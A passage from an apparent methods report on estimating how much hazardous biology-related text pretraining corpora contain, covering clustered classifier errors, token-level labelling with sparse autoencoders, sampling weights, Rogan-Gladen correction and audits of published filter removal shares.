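Suppose that 1% of harmless books are about vaccines, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the passages in those books and none in any others. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but it wrongly flags only 1% of books, because all its mistakes are in the books about vaccines. For a given average error rate, clustered mistakes always result in fewer wrongly flagged documents than the formula gives. If every passage in a book received the same label, right or wrong, the error rate for books would be just 0.1%. The 26% in the table is therefore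 closer to a worst case than a forecast.

In this example, however, clustering causes the filter to delete practically every vaccine book, the kind of text that a developer filtering for biological weapons would most like to keep. An average over all books would hide that loss.

Clustering also makes it less effective to require two flagged passages instead of one. If errors were independent, this rule would cut false flags on books from 26% to 3.7%. But it would still wrongly flag nearly all the vaccine books, which have about 30 wrongly flagged passages each. It would also usually miss the textbook, which has only one hazardous paragraph. A classifier that misses one hazardous passage because of unusual notation will probably miss a second passage by the same author, so the 96% recall above is too optimistic.

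How strongly errors cluster depends on the classifier and the corpus, so a researcher can't calculate the false-flag rate for books from the rate for passages. The researcher has to run the complete rule on harmless books and count how many it flags.

### Labelling tokens directly

A token classifier could in principle mark only the 300 hazardous tokens in the textbook, but examples to train it on are hard to get. Labelling millions of individual tokens is laborious, whereas people and language models can label documents fairly easily.

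Rathi and Radford solved this for medicine, their harmless stand-in, with a sparse autoencoder. A language model internally represents each token as a long list of numbers, which are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers train it to reconstruct the original numbers using as few features as possible. Many of the features respond to recognisable subjects, such as references to health or research on a particular drug.

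Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They labelled tokens in four steps:

1. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of those features responded strongly to it, at four standard deviations or more above their average.
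3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature at all, and repeated this until no more tokens changed.
4. They trained a small, cheap classifier on the labelled tokens and used that on the full corpus.

The second step requires two features because a general health feature may also respond to ordinary biochemistry. The third step lets the label cover phrases. In "insert the catheter", only the last word is distinctly medical, but Rathi and Radford wanted to label all three. They chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results. When Glarou and Jaggi rebuilt the method, they required three features instead of two.

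The last step was necessary because running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute. The small classifier combines two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. It needs both because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and the words that show which meaning applies can come before or after it. Rathi and Radford trained it on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

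Errors in token labels do not compound the way that errors in any-passage labels do. If the classifier wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless tokens, it mislabels about 150 in the textbook, and the share stays the same in a longer book. Flagging every document that contains a labelled token would make the errors compound again. In Rathi and Radford's corpus, that rule would have labelled more than three-quarters of all documents as medical.

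Rathi and Radford expected that for harder subjects an autoencoder might have too few relevant features, so they tried training token classifiers on coarser labels. A language model labelled whole documents or sentences, and every token inherited the label of the one that contained it. The resulting classifiers were only slightly worse at labelling medical tokens than one trained on the autoencoder's labels. Inherited labels probably work because a word like "the" occurs in both medical and other documents, so its labels cancel out, while "catheter" occurs almost only in medical ones.

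Token classifiers also worked better than document classifiers when the labels were poor. When Rathi and Radford trained large classifiers on labels from much weaker ones, the token classifier outperformed the weaker one that labelled its data, but the document classifier did worse than the one that labelled its data.

Inherited document labels are less certain to work for hazardous biology. About half the tokens in the documents that Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged were medical, so an inherited label was right for about half of them. In the textbook, it would be right for 0.2% of tokens. A classifier trained on such labels would mostly learn to recognise virology. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes a similar problem with toxic language, where a score for a whole document is inaccurate for the shorter samples that developers cut from it for training. The textbook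 would yield 74 samples of 2,048 tokens, and at most two would contain any part of the hazardous paragraph. Sentence labels avoid most of this error.

These methods all label tokens by subject, but developers care about what a model learns from the tokens. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how much each token in a training set improved a model's score on a test of biosecurity proxy knowledge. Their method traces each token's effect back through the training run, so it requires first training a model on the hazardous text.

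Rathi and Radford's token classifier reached an F1 of 0.894, and their document classifier reached 0.941. The token score measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes, and the document score measures agreement with a language model's verdicts on whole documents. Because the labels differ, the higher score does not show that the document classifier is better.

Only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so using the document labels as token labels would give a precision of 50% and an F1 of at most 0.67, even with perfect recall. To compare the classifiers fairly, a researcher would have to score both against the same token labels.

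F1 scores for the same unit are not always comparable either, because F1 depends on how common the target is in the test set. A classifier that catches 90% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.92 if half the test documents are hazardous, but 0.63 if one in twenty is. Glarou and Jaggi's document classifier scored 0.78 on a random sample of documents from the same web corpus that Rathi and Radford used. The gap between 0.78 and 0.94 could come from differences in the classifiers, the labels or the mix of test documents.

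### Passages that need their context

A rule that judges passages separately can miss text that is hazardous only in combination. Suppose one chapter of a book names an organism, another describes a general technique, and an appendix gives the conditions for using it on that organism. Together, the three passages might amount to instructions even though each is harmless alone. The any-passage rule would then keep the book, even if its classifier judged every passage correctly. Averaging the passage scores would not help, because none of them would be high.

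Research on question answering gives some idea of how much splitting documents can hurt performance. *ChunkRank* (2026) compared a language model that read documents whole with one that read them in chunks. The two did about equally well when the answer lay in one place. When the model had to combine facts from different places, it scored 55.1 with the whole document and 34.6 with chunks. The documents averaged only 1,300 tokens and the chunks were deliberately small, at most 256 tokens, so the gap may differ at other lengths.

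More often, a passage is hazardous by itself but hard to recognise without the text around it. *DataOrchestra* (2026) uses a model to judge the quality of training text, and includes a warning in the prompt that a chunk may start or stop mid-sentence. In Lyu and colleagues' search tests, chunks of 128 tokens did slightly worse on average than no chunking, while chunks of 1,024 tokens did much better.

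Overlapping the chunks keeps more passages intact. To guarantee that a 300-token paragraph fits inside some 500-token chunk, neighbouring chunks must overlap by about 300 tokens. The textbook then has about 750 chunks instead of 300, which takes more compute and gives the classifier more chances to flag text wrongly, though errors on overlapping chunks will be strongly correlated. Overlap doesn't always improve results. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, an overlap of 256 tokens lowered the average score from 82 to 71, and an overlap of 512 scored 81 but nearly doubled the running time.

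*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) describes a technique called late chunking, in which the model first processes the entire document, so that its representation of each token can reflect text from anywhere else in the document. The program then divides the tokens into chunks and averages their representations within each chunk. A classifier could score these chunks separately while still using an abbreviation's definition from forty pages earlier, provided that the model's context window was long enough to hold both the definition and the chunk.

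A large language model could label each passage after reading the whole document, but running one over hundreds of millions of documents is expensive. A developer can instead use a cheap classifier to choose which documents the large model reads. But if that classifier judges passages one at a time, it probably won't select a book that is hazardous only when several passages are read together.

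## Sampling and estimating

A human expert or a large language model can carefully judge a few thousand documents, even when judging a whole corpus would cost too much. Researchers can therefore label a random sample and use it to estimate prevalence in the rest. How they draw the sample determines which figure they estimate.

### Drawing documents or tokens

A researcher can estimate document prevalence by drawing documents at random with equal probability and calculating the share that are hazardous. To estimate token prevalence, the researcher can pick random token positions in the corpus, read the passage around each one, and calculate the share of sampled tokens that lie inside hazardous text. The passage serves only as context, so a token just outside a hazardous paragraph counts as harmless.

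Random tokens come from long documents more often than from short ones. A random token is 150 times as likely to come from a book of 150,000 tokens as from a web page of 1,000. The table shows what 10,000 draws of each kind would yield, on average, from the invented corpus of a million documents.

| Draws | Random documents | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| From web pages | 9,700 | 7,175 |
| From papers | 290 | 1,716 |
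| From books | 10 | 1,109 |
| From hazardous documents | 8.8 | 147 |
| Inside hazardous text | – | 2.5 |

The 147 tokens from hazardous documents make up 1.47% of the token sample, which matches the removed-token share, not the document prevalence.

With suitable weights, either sample can estimate all three figures:

| To estimate | From random documents | From random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Document prevalence | Count each document once | Weight each draw by 1 ÷ document length |
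| Removed-token share | Weight each document by its length | Count each draw once |
| Token prevalence | Divide hazardous tokens by all tokens in the sample | Count each draw once |

For the first two figures, the estimate is the total weight of the draws from hazardous documents divided by the total weight of all draws. In the token sample, weighting by 1 ÷ length gives the 147 draws from hazardous documents a total weight of 0.00651 and all 10,000 draws a total weight of 7.40. Their ratio is 0.088%, the correct document prevalence.

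Social media companies face a similar choice of weights. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. The formula is the one for the removed-token share, with views in place of tokens. To find more violations, Pinterest samples items with high risk-model scores more often, then corrects for this by dividing each item's weight by its chance of selection. These samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn in proportion to views alone.

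A researcher could use a hazard classifier's scores in the same way. Every document would still need some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for documents that the sample could never include. Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying views by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the score itself, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights.

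### Passages from the same document

Labelling several passages from each document saves effort, because the labeller has already read much of the context. But passages from one document tend to resemble each other, so 16 passages from one paper usually provide less information than 16 from different papers. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which this resemblance increases an estimate's variance:

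design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of passages from each document, and ρ measures how similar they are. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) defines ρ as the variance between groups divided by the total variance. With 16 passages per document and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.3, or 5.5. Ten thousand passages from 625 documents then carry as much information as about 1,800 independent passages. If ρ were 1, they would carry only as much information as 625 independent passages, one per document.

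When hazardous passages are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second passage from a document is hazardous if the first one is. At a ρ of 0.3, each hazardous passage in the sample comes with an average of 4.5 others from the same document, making a group of about 5.5.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. In the invented corpus, each hazardous paper has one hazardous passage, so clustering within papers hardly reduces precision. For manuals that are hazardous throughout, ρ would be close to 1. ρ would also be high for a label such as "virology", because most documents stick to one subject. A researcher has to estimate ρ from a pilot sample, using the same label and the same kind of documents as the main study.

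If the researcher labels every passage in each sampled document, long documents contribute far more passages than short ones. For groups of unequal size, Stevenson gives another version of the formula:

design effect = 1 + ((CV² + 1) × mean passages per document − 1)ρ

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the number of passages per document divided by its mean. Documents in the invented corpus have 2.7 passages on average. With that average and ρ at 0.3, the simple formula gives a design effect of 1.5, but the version for unequal groups gives 12, mostly because of the books.

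Labeling fewer passages from more documents is usually better. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* describes a national health survey whose planners likewise concluded that adding groups was more efficient than examining more people in each. With two passages from each of 5,000 documents and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect falls to 1.3, and the 10,000 passages provide about as much information as 7,700 independent ones. If the researcher draws documents with probability proportional to their length, every passage has about the same chance of selection and needs no further weighting.

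### When hazardous text is rare

A sample may contain no hazardous documents even if the corpus does. If prevalence is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random documents is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on prevalence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm. The bound is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, or 0.03% for a sample of 10,000 documents. A corpus of a million documents could therefore contain about 300 hazardous ones even if the sample contained none. If those 300 were all books, they would hold 3.3% of the invented corpus's tokens, so a low bound on document prevalence does not guarantee a low removed-token share.

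When passages are drawn in groups, *n* should be the number of independent passages that would give the same precision. With a design effect of 5.5, a sample of 10,000 passages is equivalent to about 1,800 independent ones, so finding no hazardous passages in it still allows for a passage prevalence of 0.16%.

In the invented corpus, a random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about nine hazardous ones: two web pages, six papers and one book. A researcher who found nine could say with 95% confidence only that document prevalence was between 0.04% and 0.17%. By Stevenson's formula, estimating prevalence to within 20% of its true value would require sampling about 98,000 of the corpus's million documents. For a disease that affected 15% of cattle, the same precision would require sampling only 545 animals.

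The estimate of the removed-token share depends almost entirely on how many hazardous books are in the sample. This sample has one, which gives the correct value of 1.47%. The estimate would be about 0.4% with none and 2.6% with two. Samples of this size would miss all the hazardous books 37% of the time and include two or more 26% of the time.

Dobi and colleagues check for this problem by calculating an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. When the researcher weights 10,000 random documents from the invented corpus by length, the effective sample size is only about 720.

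### Sampling each source separately

To avoid leaving the number of books in the sample to chance, a researcher can divide the corpus into groups, called strata, sample each one separately, and weight each group's result by its share of all documents or tokens. Stevenson notes that this improves precision when the differences between groups are much larger than the differences within them. The amount of hazardous text probably varies a lot by source. O'Brien and colleagues report that the vast majority of the documents they filtered out of their second training set came from a single collection of research papers.

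In the invented corpus, 10,000 random documents contain about 13.5 million tokens. A researcher could instead label 2,700 web pages, 600 papers and 40 books for the same amount of reading. That sample would contain about four hazardous books and twelve hazardous papers. The standard error (the typical sampling error) of the removed-token share would fall from 1.1 to 0.5 percentage points, while that of document prevalence would rise only from 0.030 to 0.032.

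Grouping documents by length within a source also helps, especially if a few are extremely long. For example, the researcher should put the Pile's 28-million-token encyclopedia in its own group and always label it, because including or missing it by chance could change the whole estimate.

### Correcting for classifier errors

When a classifier labels the sample or the whole corpus, its mistakes can outnumber the hazardous documents it finds. Correcting for them requires its sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of harmless units that it correctly leaves unflagged. The share of units it flags, or apparent prevalence, is:

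apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% labels the invented corpus, where the true document prevalence is 0.088%. It flags 792 of the 880 hazardous documents, along with 999 harmless ones. The apparent prevalence is therefore 0.18%, about twice the true figure.

Solving the equation for true prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for disease screening:

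true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, that is 0.00079 ÷ 0.899, or 0.088%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same correction when language models do the labelling. It shows that an uncorrected figure is too high when the true share is low, and too low when the true share is high. With the classifier in this example, the uncorrected figure would be too high whenever the true share was below about 1%.

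For rare text, the corrected estimate depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the researcher in the example wrongly assumed a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected estimate would be 0.099%, close to the true figure. Assuming a specificity of 99.95% would raise the estimate to 0.144%, and assuming 99.8% would make it negative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that impossible results like this arise when no true prevalence could have produced the observed figure at the assumed error rates.

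Researchers usually have to estimate both error rates from labels that people have checked. The variance of the corrected figure then has three parts:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*a* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*b*] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *p* is the apparent prevalence in *n* units and *t* is the corrected prevalence. The researcher has measured the sensitivity *s* on *a* hazardous units and the specificity *c* on *b* harmless ones. When *t* is tiny, the sensitivity term is close to zero, but the specificity term is not. In the example, measuring sensitivity on 100 hazardous documents would contribute a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. Measuring specificity on 10,000 harmless documents would contribute 0.035 points, which is 40% of the estimate.

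It often takes less work to check the flagged documents by hand. Checking a few hundred of the 1,791 flags would show that about 44% were correct, so the classifier had found roughly 790 hazardous documents. The researcher could then check a random sample of 10,000 unflagged documents for ones it missed. Finding none would still allow for about 300 missed documents, or a total of up to about 1,090. Finding one would add about 100 to the estimate, because each sampled document represents about 100 unflagged ones.

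Sensitivity and specificity must be measured on the same unit as the prevalence. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% on passages, and a researcher uses it with the any-passage rule. If its errors were independent, it would flag 0.34% of the documents in the invented corpus, partly because a longer document gives it more chances to flag a harmless passage. Correcting that figure with the passage error rates gives a document prevalence of 0.27%, three times the true value, while using error rates measured on whole documents gives 0.088%.

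Veterinary researchers face the same problem when they count a herd as infected if any animal tests positive. *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle*, a survey in Cameroon, reports that testing ten animals would detect 84% of herds in which 15% of the animals had been exposed to brucellosis. Testing more animals per herd also raises the chance that a disease-free herd will test positive.

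*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that judged an automated ordering assistant, illustrates the correction by combining a flag rate for individual turns of conversation with a recall figure for types of defect. The result suggests that the judge's figures were three to six times too low, but the study warns that this is only a rough indication because the units don't match. The correction cannot help when there are no flags to scale up, as in one batch where the judge flagged nothing although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

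The error rates used to correct a count also have to come from text like the text being counted. Mendu and colleagues tested their labelling prompt on 491 web pages chosen to cover many kinds of harm. If each toxic page involved only one kind of harm, their published counts imply that the prompt wrongly flagged about 6% of the non-toxic pages. But it flagged 4.1% of a million random pages from Common Crawl, so correcting that figure with the test-set error rates would give a negative prevalence. Many of the non-toxic test pages discussed harmful subjects neutrally, which probably made them harder to classify than ordinary web pages.

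Errors can differ by source within one corpus too. When O'Brien and colleagues sampled the documents their filter had removed, most of those from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were probably harmless. A researcher who samples each source separately can also measure the error rates and apply the correction for each source.

When a sample contains several passages per document, the margin of error has to reflect both clustering and classifier mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper. It draws a new set of whole papers from the original sample 10,000 times, each time randomly varying the classifier's error rates and recalculating the corrected figure. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. For a corpus, the researcher would redraw whole documents, keeping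 their passages together.

### Repeated text

A corpus may contain many copies of the same text, such as reposted articles and slightly different versions of a web page. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-baseline, a heavily filtered web corpus, and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. If the filter kept the same share of text both times, the larger version had only about five times as much distinct text.

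A small random sample rarely reveals this repetition because it rarely includes two copies of the same document. It still correctly estimates prevalence among stored records, since a text with 40 copies is 40 times as likely to appear in the sample as a text with one copy. But to estimate prevalence among distinct texts, researchers must search the full corpus for copies of each sampled document and weight it by one divided by the number of copies.

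Developers may also train on the same record several times. Fang and colleagues found that ten passes over a filtered dataset could produce a better model than one pass over a dataset ten times as large, if they adjusted the training settings. If a corpus holds 40 copies of a hazardous paper and the developer trains on each copy three times, the paper would appear once in a list of distinct texts, 40 times in the stored corpus and 120 times in training.

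To estimate token prevalence in training, the researcher multiplies each record's tokens by *c*, the number of times the developer trains on that record:

token prevalence in training = sum of (*c* × hazardous tokens) ÷ sum of (*c* × all tokens)

If *c* is the same for every record, it cancels out of the prevalence calculation. Three passes over the whole corpus leave prevalence unchanged, although the model trains on three times as many hazardous tokens. That count does not show how much more the model learns. Prevalence changes only if the developer repeats some records more than others, as in the earlier version of the invented corpus, which had six copies of every paper.

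One weight per source may not be enough. Fang and colleagues also tested methods that set the number of copies for each document, based partly on a quality score. If the score favours technical writing, training could repeat hazardous papers more often than other documents from the same source. A researcher with access to the final sequence of training text can avoid these calculations by drawing random tokens from it, because it already includes every copy and every pass.

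## Reading and reporting published figures

To interpret a published prevalence figure, a reader needs to know which unit the researchers counted and which rule they used to label it. A breakdown by Rathi and Radford shows how much the rule alone can matter. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and studied it in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value.

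### Three answers for one corpus

Rathi and Radford ran their token classifier on the corpus and calculated the share of each document's tokens that were medical. About 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than 10% medical. Their separate document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical. The question "how many documents are medical?" therefore has three answers:

| Rule for calling a document medical | Share of documents |
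|---|---|
| At least one token is medical | 77% |
| More than 10% of tokens are medical | 37% |
| The document classifier judges it medical | 18% |

The corpus and the unit are the same in every row, but the highest answer is four times the lowest.

The 77% is the least reliable of the three figures, because one wrong label is enough for a document to be counted as medical. If the token classifier mislabelled one non-medical token in 1,000, with independent errors, it would find at least one "medical" token in 63% of 1,000-token documents that contained no medicine. Some documents in the 77% also mention medicine only in passing. One sample document that Rathi and Radford print is about hydroponic farming and names two foodborne illnesses in a single sentence.

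All three answers depend on what counts as medicine. Rathi and Radford mostly followed the topics in the medical exams they used to test their models. They included virology, immunology and human physiology but excluded epidemiology, public health and psychiatry. They also chose FineWeb-Edu because models trained on the ordinary version of the same web corpus did poorly on the tests. The percentages are therefore probably higher than they would be for ordinary web pages.

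Together, the three figures give only a range for token prevalence, which none of them measures directly. If all documents are the same length, and the 18% that the document classifier flagged are all among the 37% that are more than 10% medical, token prevalence could be between 11% and 32%. About half the tokens in the flagged documents are medical, which is 9% of the corpus. The other 19% of documents that are more than 10% medical add between 2% and 19%, and the 40% with smaller amounts add at most 4%. The range also mixes two labellers, because the "half" comes from the sparse autoencoder's labels and the other figures come from the classifier trained to imitate them.

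Rathi and Radford chose the 20% figure in the same paper, though a reader could mistake it for a measured token prevalence. To compare several classifiers fairly, they set each one's threshold so that it labelled exactly 20% of tokens as medical. In another experiment they varied the share from 3% to 50%.

Glarou and Jaggi followed them in fixing the share in advance, also at 20%, but they filtered documents. They deleted the highest-scoring documents until the deleted documents held 20% of the corpus's tokens, so their 20% is a removed-token share. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 instead would have left 15% of medical documents in their corpus.

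Researchers also choose the mix of text in the sets they use to train and test classifiers, so percentages from those sets don't describe a pretraining corpus. For example, half the tokens in Rathi and Radford's classifier training set were medical, and 36% of the documents in one of O'Brien and colleagues' test sets contained proxy knowledge.

### Auditing a removal share

O'Brien and colleagues report how much biology-related text their filters removed from two training sets. The main set had 409,935,485 documents and about 500 billion tokens, or an average of 1,220 tokens per document. The earlier estimate of nearly 1,400 came from EleutherAI's rounder figures. The second set had 89,061,637 documents and 50 billion tokens, an average of 561. The table gives the share of documents that each version of the filter removed, with the approximate number in brackets.

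| Filter | Main set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| List of terms alone | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
| List, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | – | 4.96% (4.4 million) |
| List, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

On the main set, the list alone removed nine times as many documents as the strictest combination of list and classifier. The rule also affects how the two sets compare. By the list alone, the second set had only a slightly larger share of flagged documents than the main set, but with the classifier at 0.5, it had more than twice the main set's share. The second result is easier to believe, because the team deliberately included a lot of scientific text in the second set.

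The 4.96% in the middle row may reflect how much text O'Brien and colleagues were willing to lose as well as how much proxy knowledge the second set contained. When they explain their choice of 0.0105, they mention that it removed about 5% of that set.

Even the simplest rule leaves some doubt about which documents count. O'Brien and colleagues say that their filter flags documents with "two or more" listed terms, but their next sentence implies that a document needs more than two. The difference could affect many documents, since a page that mentions one common biology term may well mention a second. To reproduce the 8.42%, a reader would have to check the code.

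None of these shares measures the prevalence of proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the actual training sets, because labelling enough of the text would have been too hard. They printed two randomly chosen documents from each source that the middle filter had removed. These include a paper on hepatitis B, but also an entry about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a news story about oil prices and a discussion of how to protect software from copying.

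Their published counts do allow a rough estimate of prevalence. In the sample of flagged web documents that a language model checked, 11.4% contained proxy knowledge. If that sample was representative, and if the list missed very little, the document prevalence in the main set was:

8.42% × 11.4% = 0.96%

That is close to the 0.94% that the filter removed at a threshold of 0.5. The team used the language model's judgments to help train the classifier, which weakens the agreement as evidence. But it still suggests that the true figure for proxy knowledge was nearer to 1% of documents than to 8%. Hazardous text would be rarer still, since proxy knowledge is only a harmless stand-in for it.

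### From documents to tokens

O'Brien and colleagues report removal shares only in documents, not tokens, both when they describe their training data and when they list their released models. Readers could have calculated the token share for the main set if the team had given the exact number of passes through the filtered text. To give every model the same amount of training, the team trained the filtered models for "slightly more than one epoch", or slightly more than one pass through the remaining text. If a filter removes a share *r* of the tokens and nothing replaces them, matching the original total takes 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) passes. Training for 1.05 passes would mean that the filter had removed 4.8% of the tokens, and 1.2 passes would mean 16.7%.

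For the second set, the team published a table of document and token counts for each source, which makes a conversion possible. The table leaves out three tiny collections of science questions.

| Source | Documents | Tokens | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 20.5 million | 25.0 billion | 1,220 |
| Research papers (peS2o) | 31.1 million | 11.5 billion | 368 |
| Instructions and answers (Flan) | 28.6 million | 8.4 billion | 294 |
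| Wikipedia | 6.2 million | 3.7 billion | 596 |
| StackExchange | 2.5 million | 1.4 billion | 569 |
| Whole set | 89.1 million | 50.0 billion | 561 |

This version of peS2o averages 368 tokens per record, so it must consist mostly of abstracts. The two removed peS2o documents that the team printed are both abstracts.

The simplest conversion makes two assumptions: that every removed document came from peS2o, and that the removed documents were of average length for that source. The removed-token share for the list alone is then:

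9.36% × (368 ÷ 561) = 6.1%

The same calculation turns 4.96% of documents into 3.3% of tokens, and 2.02% into 1.3%.

The first assumption is only roughly right. O'Brien and colleagues say that the vast majority of the removed documents came from peS2o, but the caption of their chart of removed documents also mentions web pages. The web pages in the second set came from the same corpus as the main set, and the list flagged 8.42% of documents in the main set. At that rate, it would have flagged about 1.7 million web pages in the second set, a fifth of all the documents it removed there. Each page has more than three times as many tokens as an average peS2o record. If the other 6.6 million documents all came from peS2o, the removed-token share rises from 6.1% to 9.1%.

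The second assumption is probably wrong too, because longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms. Papers on the target subject can also be much longer than an average peS2o record. In another experiment, the team trained models on 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge, using 305 million tokens over two passes. This is about 6,200 tokens per paper, or 17 times the peS2o average. If one in twenty of the removed peS2o documents were a full paper of that length and the rest were of average length, the removed-token share would be about 13%.

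Depending on what we reasonably assume about document length, 9.36% of documents could contain 6%, 9% or 13% of the tokens. Even this rough estimate isn't possible for the main set, because all its documents come from one source and the team gives no lengths for the ones it removed.

Publishing both document and token counts avoids guesswork. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a method for turning web crawls into training data, reports how many documents and tokens most of its filters removed. These filters target quality, not hazards, but they show how much the two counts can differ. A filter for very short pages removed 9,027,536 documents containing 0.47 billion tokens, while a filter for very long pages removed only 5,969 documents containing 1.77 billion tokens. The first filter removed about 1,500 times as many documents as the second, but only about a quarter as many tokens.

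The same list also shows a problem with denominators. *FLUX* reports that one group of quality filters removed 1.37% of tokens, but that is a percentage of the text before any filtering. A language filter had already removed 81% of that text, so the quality filters removed about 7% of the tokens that reached them.

Some of the other percentages in the list do not fit the stated total. For example, *FLUX* reports that a filter for blocked websites removed 16.8 million tokens, or 0.26%, but 16.8 million is 0.004% of the 425 billion tokens at the start. The 0.26% figure would be right for a total of about 6.4 billion tokens. Readers can catch this discrepancy only because the list includes the raw counts.

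O'Brien and colleagues' 8.42% also depends on how the data had been filtered beforehand. Their main set came from DCLM, a web corpus whose developers had already removed most low-quality pages, so the same filter could flag a very different share of an unfiltered crawl.

### Figures for other kinds of harm

Several studies have measured harmful text in web corpora, but none measured text about biological weapons. Mendu and colleagues used a prompted language model to label a million pages from each of three corpora. The labels covered five kinds of harm: hate and violence, sexual content, illegal activities, self-harm, and ideological harm such as misinformation. They called a page "toxic" if it promoted the harm, and "topical" if it discussed the subject neutrally, as a news report might.

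| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.44% |
| C4 | 2.11% | 6.81% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.63% |

With a million pages per corpus, the sampling error on the 4.1% is only about 0.04 percentage points either way. Labelling errors matter much more, as the earlier failed attempt to correct this figure showed.

The ranking of the corpora depends on which column a reader uses. Common Crawl has the largest share of toxic pages, but if pages that only discuss a harmful subject also count, FineWeb's share is at least 10.6% and Common Crawl's is at most 7.5%. Adding the categories together can overstate the total. Common Crawl's five toxic categories sum to 4.3%, more than its total of 4.1%, probably because some pages contain more than one kind of harm.

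The distinction between toxic and topical matters especially when comparing these figures with those for biology. Under Mendu and colleagues' rule, a neutral, accurate virology paper would count as harmless, or at most topical. A filter for dangerous biology may have to remove that paper because of the knowledge it contains, whether or not its author approves of misusing it. The toxic column therefore leaves out the kind of text that O'Brien and colleagues were mainly looking for.

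Two studies can report very different rates for the same kind of harm, even when both count pages from the same archive. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, cite a 2021 study by Luccioni and Viviano that found hate speech on 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages. Mendu and colleagues labelled only 0.2% of Common Crawl pages as toxic for hate and violence, and another 1.2% as topical. The two studies nearly agree on sexual content, at about 2% and 2.2% respectively. According to Mendu and colleagues, the earlier study relied on keywords. A keyword search can't distinguish a hateful page from a page about hate, but it probably makes fewer mistakes about pornography.

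Altemir Marinas and colleagues criticise both studies for relying on small samples, which could miss rare clusters of harmful pages. They built a search index for about 1.5 terabytes of web text in four languages that lets researchers find every document containing a given term. Searching all the text removes the sampling error, but researchers must still judge whether each matching document is harmful.

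Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) propose in *Safety Pretraining* that every new dataset come with a "Data Safety Report Card". One part charts the harmfulness scores, from 0 to 5, of a sample of the text. The other charts how often phrases from a fixed list occur per million tokens, in 14 categories of harm. One category covers weapons that kill indiscriminately, and five of its 50 phrases concern biology, such as "biological warfare".

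The report card counts occurrences of listed phrases per million tokens, regardless of the length of the surrounding passage, so its rate isn't a token prevalence. A history of arms control might contain "biological warfare" a hundred times, while a paragraph describing a hazardous method might contain none of the listed phrases. Maini and colleagues accept that even a safe dataset should have some matches, because it should include text that explains sensitive subjects.

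In the invented corpus of a million documents, a rate of 1.4 phrases per million tokens could come from 980 hazardous passages with two phrases each or from 1,960 harmless news stories with one each. The rate is still useful for comparing two versions of a dataset, such as before and after filtering, if the list of phrases stays the same.

Counting a phrase's occurrences also differs from counting the documents that contain it. A book that uses a phrase 100 times counts as 100 occurrences in a phrase rate, but as only one matching document in an index like the one Altemir Marinas and colleagues built.

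### Which comparisons are valid

The table below sets out what each study divided by what.

| Study | Figure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 18% | Documents that a classifier judged medical | Documents in FineWeb-Edu |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 20%, fixed in advance | Tokens in deleted documents | Tokens in the corpus |
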